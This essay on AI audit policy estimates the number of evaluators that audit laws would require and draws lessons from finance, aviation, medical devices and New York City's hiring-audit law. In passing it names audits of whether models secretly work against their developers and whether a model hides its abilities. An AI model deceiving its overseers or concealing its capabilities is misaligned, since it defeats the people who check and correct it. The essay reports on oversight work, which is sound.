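The short review resembles the investigation that followed a security incident at OpenAI in July. Three researchers spent six days on site, and the table adds about six more days for analysis and writing. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four people could write 18 such reports a year, but a law that relied on these reports would give the public little assurance.

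The size of the full investigation is based on the work of Apollo Research, a British evaluator that is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They are investigating one kind of risk, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. A law about catastrophic risks would also have to cover attacks on computer networks, biological weapons and theft of the models, so the last row assumes four teams. Some of their work would overlap, so 167 is probably too high for these six companies.

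Fully investigating each company every four months would therefore require more evaluators than METR's entire staff of about 35, and the largest version would require nearly five times as many. If each yearly compliance audit took four auditors six weeks, the audits would add only about three people.

Other assumptions could change these figures a great deal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, METR said its top priority was developing the science of evaluation and that it didn't want audits to get in the way. If evaluators spent half their time on research, every figure in the table would double. Restrictions on access also take up time. Mowshowitz explains that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The figures would double again if the law covered twelve companies. If states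 refused to accept one another's audits, the work would multiply for no benefit.

Six people may not be enough to audit even one company. METR has six staff at Anthropic with office space, company laptops and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and that whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed. His firm works in AI security, so he may overestimate the need for auditors, but his account of how audits go wrong is plausible.

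These numbers are still small on a national scale. At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, 167 evaluators would cost about $84 million, slightly less than the UK institute's annual budget. Finding people who can lead is harder than funding the work. If each senior evaluator can supervise three juniors, the third row implies about 11 senior people and the last about 42, and nearly all the candidates already work at AI companies, public institutes or existing evaluators.

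Fortune (2026) presents the opposite argument, that METR, Apollo, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise but there is no system that requires and rewards audits. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. This view is convincing for compliance audits and ordinary computer security, but less so for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, which few people at accounting firms have tried to do. Irwin quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who says that very few people can answer such technical questions. But Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, thinks the staffing problem can be overcome with a concerted effort.

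### Finance, aviation and medical devices

Finance has the kind of workforce that AI auditing lacks. Accountants qualify through standard exams, spend years as juniors on real audits and work for firms large enough to train thousands of them. Publicly traded companies pay these firms for audits, and a non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors. Government examiners also work permanently at large American banks. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to this one, but a large bank has a team of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

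Even a large, well-trained profession can fail if companies choose their own auditors. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give the best rating, the bank could go to another. Many of the ratings were far too generous, and the agencies faced no penalty until years later. AI evaluators also sign contracts with AI companies, which the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan regards as a possible conflict of interest.

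A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from every AI company and assigning the auditors itself. That would also help with staffing, because an evaluation organisation that knows it will get a certain number of audits a year can hire before the work arrives.

The American aviation regulator can authorise some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf, since it can't employ an expert on every part of an aircraft. At the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. In 2020 Congress gave the regulator more control over who may do this work. AI companies could supply checkers in the same way, who would know the systems better than outsiders. But the government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a company's managers were pressuring the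 checkers.

Medical device regulation is the closest parallel to a law passed before enough auditors are ready to apply it. In 2017 the European Union passed stricter rules, to be applied by private certifiers known as notified bodies. The certifiers first needed new approval, and by October 2022 they had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. The next year, the EU postponed the main deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly because hospitals risked losing devices they depended on. Many manufacturers had also contributed to the delay by applying late. An AI law covering only six companies would be easier to carry out, but each evaluation would be newer and harder than most device checks, and a four-month cycle would allow no time for a backlog.

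### Safety staff where people use AI

All these audits examine the companies that build models. Some safety specialists argue that this is the wrong place for the experts, and that every organisation that uses AI for something important needs its own safety staff. A developer can't foresee what a hospital or power company will connect the model to, or how staff there will behave after six months of trusting it.

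Evidence from other industries strongly supports this argument. Airlines have their own safety departments even though they don't build aircraft. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to have every important model, including those from outside suppliers, checked by people who hadn't built it. A test on a hospital's own patients showed how badly Epic's sepsis alarm performed there, which no audit of Epic's offices could have shown.

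The argument is weaker if it means that every user needs an AI safety researcher. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and putting one specialist in each would take three to six times as many people as the AI safety field had at the end of 2025. Most of this work also calls for different knowledge. A nurse or medical statistician with some training in machine learning could better judge when to switch off a faulty alarm than someone who has spent years studying whether models deceive their developers.

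Small hospitals could share a team to design AI tests and analyse the results, as long as each hospital had someone who knew its wards. How much an organisation spends on checking an AI system should depend on what the system can do there. A program that drafts meeting notes may need only a manager who checks complaints, but one that recommends drug doses needs regular testing by people who didn't install it.

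Developers have to remain responsible for some risks, whatever users do. If a model will explain to anyone how to make a biological weapon, a hospital can't prevent that, even with excellent safety staff. A hospital also can't examine how the developer trained the model. Local staff would therefore reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes, but they wouldn't reduce the number of senior evaluators that a law on catastrophic risks requires.

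### Whether audit laws should wait

The case for waiting is that an audit by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. Customers and officials may relax because a report exists, and a company can point to it after an accident. A sudden legal requirement for audits could also move the same few experts from the public institutes to the auditors without adding any. If the UK institute lost ten senior people to auditors, the public would lose some of its best existing checks.

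New York City did the reverse, requiring audits of programs that employers use for hiring and promotion when there were only a handful of reputable AI auditing firms, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). Auditors then formed a professional association that planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. New York's law wasn't the only cause, since other cities and countries were passing audit laws too, but one would expect a profession to begin this way once it has paying customers.

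Lucas Wright and colleagues later checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, so some of the others may have had good reason not to publish. Weak enforcement explains this result better than a shortage of auditors does. A legal duty to commission audits may produce some auditors, but it won't produce many if companies can easily avoid hiring them.

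Waiting also has a drawback, because few people will train for a job that doesn't exist. METR said in its older statement that its audit capacity would depend partly on whether governments required such work. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, suggests in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that insurers or large customers might create demand without a law. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to pay for, and may not ask for the most expensive tests of catastrophic risk.

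A law could instead set a firm date and increase the work in steps. It could require compliance audits at once, since lawyers, accountants and security specialists can do most of them. In the first year it might also require one full investigation at each of the three companies with the most powerful models, which would take 7 evaluators on the assumptions above. One investigation at each of the six companies in the second year would take 14 evaluators, and the full cycle of three a year at each company would take 42. Evaluators could use the early investigations to train juniors, who would otherwise have no real cases to practise on.

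The law would have to set out the steps from the start. If legislators promise only to consider stricter audits later, evaluation organisations have no reason to hire in advance, and companies have an incentive to argue that there still aren't enough auditors. The law could let the regulator delay a step once, if the regulator published how many qualified people had applied and how many audits were overdue.

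The planned Jacobs and Beyer bill includes a transition of this kind, with the government doing some of the audits until enough outside organisations exist. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it couldn't do many audits on $10 million a year. It would also be recruiting from the same small group as the outside auditors meant to take over from it. Congress could reduce that competition by letting CAISI's evaluators and their teams move together to approved auditors when the transition ends, under the same rules on shares and later jobs.

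Auditors also need the power to get results, or experienced people may not want the job. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A senior engineer who can fix faults at an AI company has little reason to leave for a job writing reports the company may ignore. If companies had to fix the faults auditors reported or publicly explain why they hadn't, auditing jobs would be easier to fill, even at lower salaries.
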